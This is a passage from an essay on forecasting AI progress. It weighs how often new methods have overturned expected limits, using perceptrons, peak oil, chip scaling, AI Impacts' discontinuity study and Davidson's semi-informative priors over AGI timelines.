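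Developers may now slow down on purpose, so a later date would not necessarily mean that pretraining had reached a limit. Pachocki wants companies to agree on levels of loss that they will not pass until they can monitor their models better. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

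## How often new methods have overturned expected limits

A new method might always pass a limit that researchers found for an old one, but a forecaster needs to know how often this happens. OpenAI's sudden drop in loss is one recent case, and there are many older ones in the history of technology.

### Perceptrons

In the 1960s as many as a hundred research groups experimented with the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had invented. A perceptron decides whether a picture fits a pattern by adding up evidence from detectors, each of which looks at some points of the picture and gives a 1 or a 0. The answer is yes if

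a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ > θ

The φs are the detectors' outputs, the a's are their weights, and θ is a threshold. Training changed the weights and the threshold but not the detectors.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved that such machines cannot do certain things. One theorem covers perceptrons whose detectors each see only a small area. These perceptrons cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their ends:

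1. The first figure is in two pieces, so its sum must be below the threshold.
2. Changing the left end joins the pieces, so this change must raise the sum above the threshold.
3. Changing only the right end also joins them, so this change must raise the sum above the threshold too.
4. Changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces again. No detector sees both ends, so the two increases add up, and the perceptron wrongly accepts the figure as connected.

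Another theorem, which Yuxi Liu restates in modern terms, is that a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one of its detectors takes input from every point.

Minsky and Papert's proofs are still valid. They also observed that perceptrons did well on very simple problems and much worse on harder ones, and that making them bigger usually helped little. This early scaling result was right about the machines of the time. But in their last chapter they also gave their intuitive judgment that adding layers would be fruitless, and called for research to check this.

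*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a way to train the detectors as well. Backpropagation, the backward pass that developers still use to train language models, adjusts the weights in every layer, so the network can develop useful detectors of its own. These detectors can respond to the whole picture. Papert (1988) later wrote that readers had taken *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown much less.

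Backpropagation became widely known 17 years after *Perceptrons* was published in 1969, and a deep network won the ImageNet contest 26 years after that. A prediction in 1969 that neural networks would achieve little in the next decade would have been correct.

### Peak oil

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast when US oil production would peak. Production of a finite resource has to rise, reach a maximum and fall, and the total can't exceed the amount that companies can recover. Researchers often express the idea with this equation:

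dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/U)

In Hubbert's model, oil production peaks when companies have extracted half of the oil they will ever recover. He expected the peak in about 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels and about 1970 if it was 200 billion. Adding a third to the total delayed the expected peak by only about five years because production was growing quickly. Estimates of when training text will run out also change little with the size of the stock, because the use of text is growing quickly too.

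US oil production did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract oil from shale that was too dense for it to flow through. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024.

Hubbert was right that a finite stock implies a peak, but the size of the recoverable stock depended on drilling methods. Estimates of the stock of high-quality text similarly rose when researchers learned to filter web pages. Companies had used hydraulic fracturing commercially since 1949, so Hubbert could have known about the technique without being able to foresee its effect half a century later. His followers expected the 1970 production record to stand, and it did for 48 years.

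### The end of chip scaling

Each transistor on a chip has a thin insulating layer under its gate, the part that switches the current on and off. Manufacturers made this layer thinner with each generation. In 1999 David Muller and colleagues at Bell Labs reported in Nature that a layer of silicon dioxide, the usual material, had to be at least 0.7 nanometers thick to work, or about four silicon atoms. Rough surfaces raised the practical limit to 1.2 nanometers. Intel reached 1.2 nanometers a few years later and stayed there for two generations of chips.

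In 2007 Intel switched to a hafnium-based material for the insulating layer under the gate. The gate's control over the current depends on the layer's capacitance, which is proportional to κ/t, where t is the thickness and κ is a property of the material. Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9 and hafnium oxide about 20. A 3-nanometer layer of hafnium oxide therefore works like 0.6 nanometers of silicon dioxide, which is below the limit that Muller and colleagues found and that still holds for silicon dioxide.

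Engineers in the 1980s also expected that printing circuits with light would stop working for features smaller than about one micrometer. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure is

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Physics prevents k₁ from falling below 0.25, but manufacturers cut the wavelength from 436 nanometers to 193 and eventually to 13.5, put water under the lens to increase the numerical aperture, and exposed the same layer several times.

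Manufacturers foresaw these limits and spent years and billions of dollars on replacements. AI developers now have a similar incentive, which neural network researchers in the 1970s lacked.

### Limits that held

Processor clock speeds stopped rising rapidly in about 2005. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, so manufacturers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. But lowering the voltage further would have required transistors that switch on at a lower voltage, and these leak more current when they are off. At room temperature, leakage rises about tenfold each time engineers lower that switching voltage by 60 to 100 millivolts.

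Intel's Pentium 4 reached a clock speed of 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, more than 100 times that of a fast personal computer in 1990. Intel had expected the design to reach 10 gigahertz. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz. Researchers have built transistors that leak less current, but these have not replaced the ordinary kind in commercial processors.

When clock speeds hit a limit, chipmakers put more processors on each chip, and GPUs with thousands of simple processors later made deep learning practical. Total computing power kept growing even though the limit on clock speed held. Similarly, a limit on pretraining might hold while AI systems keep improving through reinforcement learning.

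Airliners have barely gotten faster since the Boeing 707 of 1958, which cruised at a little over 80 percent of the speed of sound. The Boeing 787 cruises at 85 percent. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde carried passengers at twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. Only 14 entered airline service. A new method can therefore get past a physical limit and still fail because few customers will pay for it.

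### Why people remember the overturned limits

These cases are not a random sample, so the proportion of overturned limits among them can't be used to estimate how often new methods overturn expected limits. Collections of famous wrong predictions have the same problem. People retell stories of confident experts proved wrong by a surprising invention, but rarely of limits that held, such as another year in which airliners flew no faster.

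People can badly overestimate how often new methods overturn expected limits if they remember the overturned limits more often than the ones that held. Suppose experts announced 110 limits, and new methods overturned 10 of them. If people remember half of the overturned limits and 2 percent of the other 100, they remember five that were overturned and two that held. Overturned limits then seem to make up 71 percent of cases, when the true figure is 9 percent.

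The opposite error is also possible, because a limit that has held so far may still be overturned. In 2000, any list of limits that had held would have included Hubbert's forecast for United States oil production. People who believe in a limit may also stop looking for ways around it.

### Counting sudden jumps in technology

A systematic count avoids some of these problems. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in past technologies to help judge whether AI might make one. The research group collected about 90 suggestions from acquaintances, online questions, a bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It chose those that looked likely to contain jumps and had usable data, and ended up with 38 trends, such as ship size, bridge spans and the strength of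 chess programs.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years since last value

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If an invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from an established trend.

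The study found 39 large jumps, of which 14 were robust. Ten events caused these 14, including the first nuclear weapons, two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1 percent per trend per year but accounted for 14 percent of all progress.

Few of the ten events overturned an expected limit. Some happened because someone decided to build something unusually big, such as the steamship Great Eastern or the George Washington Bridge. The clearest exception is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*), but researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature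 in 1986 and another that worked above 90 kelvins the next year. Nuclear weapons are arguably a second exception, because Rutherford had dismissed atomic power.

Someone watching the right trend could have foreseen some of the jumps. The Wright brothers' first airplane was about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but it could not fly far. Airplanes then got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When one had enough range in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as any ship. Someone studying airplanes might have predicted this, which they could not have done from data on ships alone. For AI, this is a reason to measure how quickly rival training methods improve while they are still worse than the leading one.

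AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so it treats the frequency of jumps it found as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had made a big jump and guessed that about 4 would meet the stricter standard of AI Impacts. For technologies that jump at all, he estimated a chance of about 1 percent a year. His sample is less biased, but he judged the cases more quickly, relying mostly on Wikipedia articles. A member of AI Impacts replied that the group had studied eight of the same technologies and found jumps in only three, although Sempere had listed nearly all eight as plausible big jumps.

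Another criticism is that measuring jumps in years makes them almost impossible in a fast-moving field. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a ten-year jump would require a training run about a million times as large as the last one. By the same measure, the fall in OpenAI's loss between February and November 2026 was a jump of less than five years, even counted as a single event. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was also less than ten years ahead of the trend, although it changed the direction of the field.

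A commenter on Sempere's post argues that with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, researchers can make almost anything look gradual, including the Industrial Revolution. Such changes may still have surprised people at the time. The low rate that AI Impacts found is therefore stronger evidence against enormous leaps on a single measure than against changes of method that would make a forecast wrong.

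### Counting shifts in AI

A count of changes in AI itself gives a much higher rate. One reasonable list for 2012 to 2026 has three: deep learning's success in image recognition in 2012, the transformer in 2017, and reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning in 2024. Three in 14 years is a rate of about 0.21 a year. If shifts arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one within t years is

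P = 1 − e^(−λt)

For five years this gives 1 − e^(−1.07), or 66 percent. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a shift.

| What counts as a shift | Number, 2012–2026 | Rate per year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replacement for neural networks | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| A new leading network design for language (the transformer) | 1 | 0.07 | 30% |
| The original list without 2012 | 2 | 0.14 | 51% |
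| The original list | 3 | 0.21 | 66% |
| The original list plus AlphaGo, GPT-3, image diffusion models and training on human feedback | 7 | 0.50 | 92% |

The zero in the first row is too low, because 14 years without an event can't show that one will never happen. The third row corrects for the choice of starting year, which people picked because a shift happened then. For a change as large as the transformer, the Lindy rule that Alexander used gives 36 percent over five years, close to the second row.

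Defining a paradigm shift as a change after which the old scaling laws fail doesn't establish how many there have been. The definition can't be tested on the 2012 move to deep learning, because nobody had fitted such laws to the methods it replaced. The transformer and reinforcement learning are both borderline cases.

Even with an agreed definition, three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the rate is constant, three events in 14 years give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.63 a year. The chance of a shift within five years could then be anywhere from 20 to 96 percent. The rate may not be constant, since far more people now work on AI and AI systems have begun to help them.

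These figures also cover only the chance that a new method arrives, and the chance that it removes a particular shortage is lower. The transformer saved compute, but developers responded by using far more compute and text than before. A method that made models better at using images would do little to help a company that had run out of electricity.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used a more careful method to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036. AGI is a single achievement rather than a series of changes in method, but data are similarly scarce. Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability even to something that has never happened. After n years of failure, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years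 without AGI, and the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 percent by 2036.

The trouble is that the rule starts with an even chance of success in the very first year. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, researchers in 1956 would have had to expect AGI within ten years with 91 percent probability. Davidson replaced the even chance with an explicit first-year probability, p₁. In his preferred version, the chance after n failures is

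1 ÷ (1/p₁ + n)

His central value for p₁ is 1 in 300. After 64 failures, the chance falls only to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4 percent. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence against success if quick success was unlikely from the start.

Davidson chose p₁ by comparing AGI with other ambitious scientific goals, technologies that transformed society, and mathematical conjectures, though he called all these comparisons weak. Each notable open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. OpenAI's string of solutions in 2026 suggests that this rate will not hold now that AI can do mathematics. Historical rates, like scaling laws, can depend on the methods in use at the time.

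A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects that the method is useless because a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning. But p₁, the chance that the first trial succeeds, can also describe how long the whole effort should take. In Davidson's preferred version, a p₁ of 1 in 300 means an even chance of success within 299 years of research. People can debate that figure, but it is still a guess.

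The result also depends on how one measures effort. Davidson's central estimate rises from 4 to 8 percent if he counts each 1 percent increase in total research work as a trial, and to 15 percent if he instead counts each 1 percent increase in the size of the largest training run. After combining these versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, his estimate was 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. If the rate of discovery depends on compute, a shortage of compute would also delay any new method that might overcome the shortage.

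Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. AI has since improved so much that leaving out this evidence now probably makes the estimates too low.
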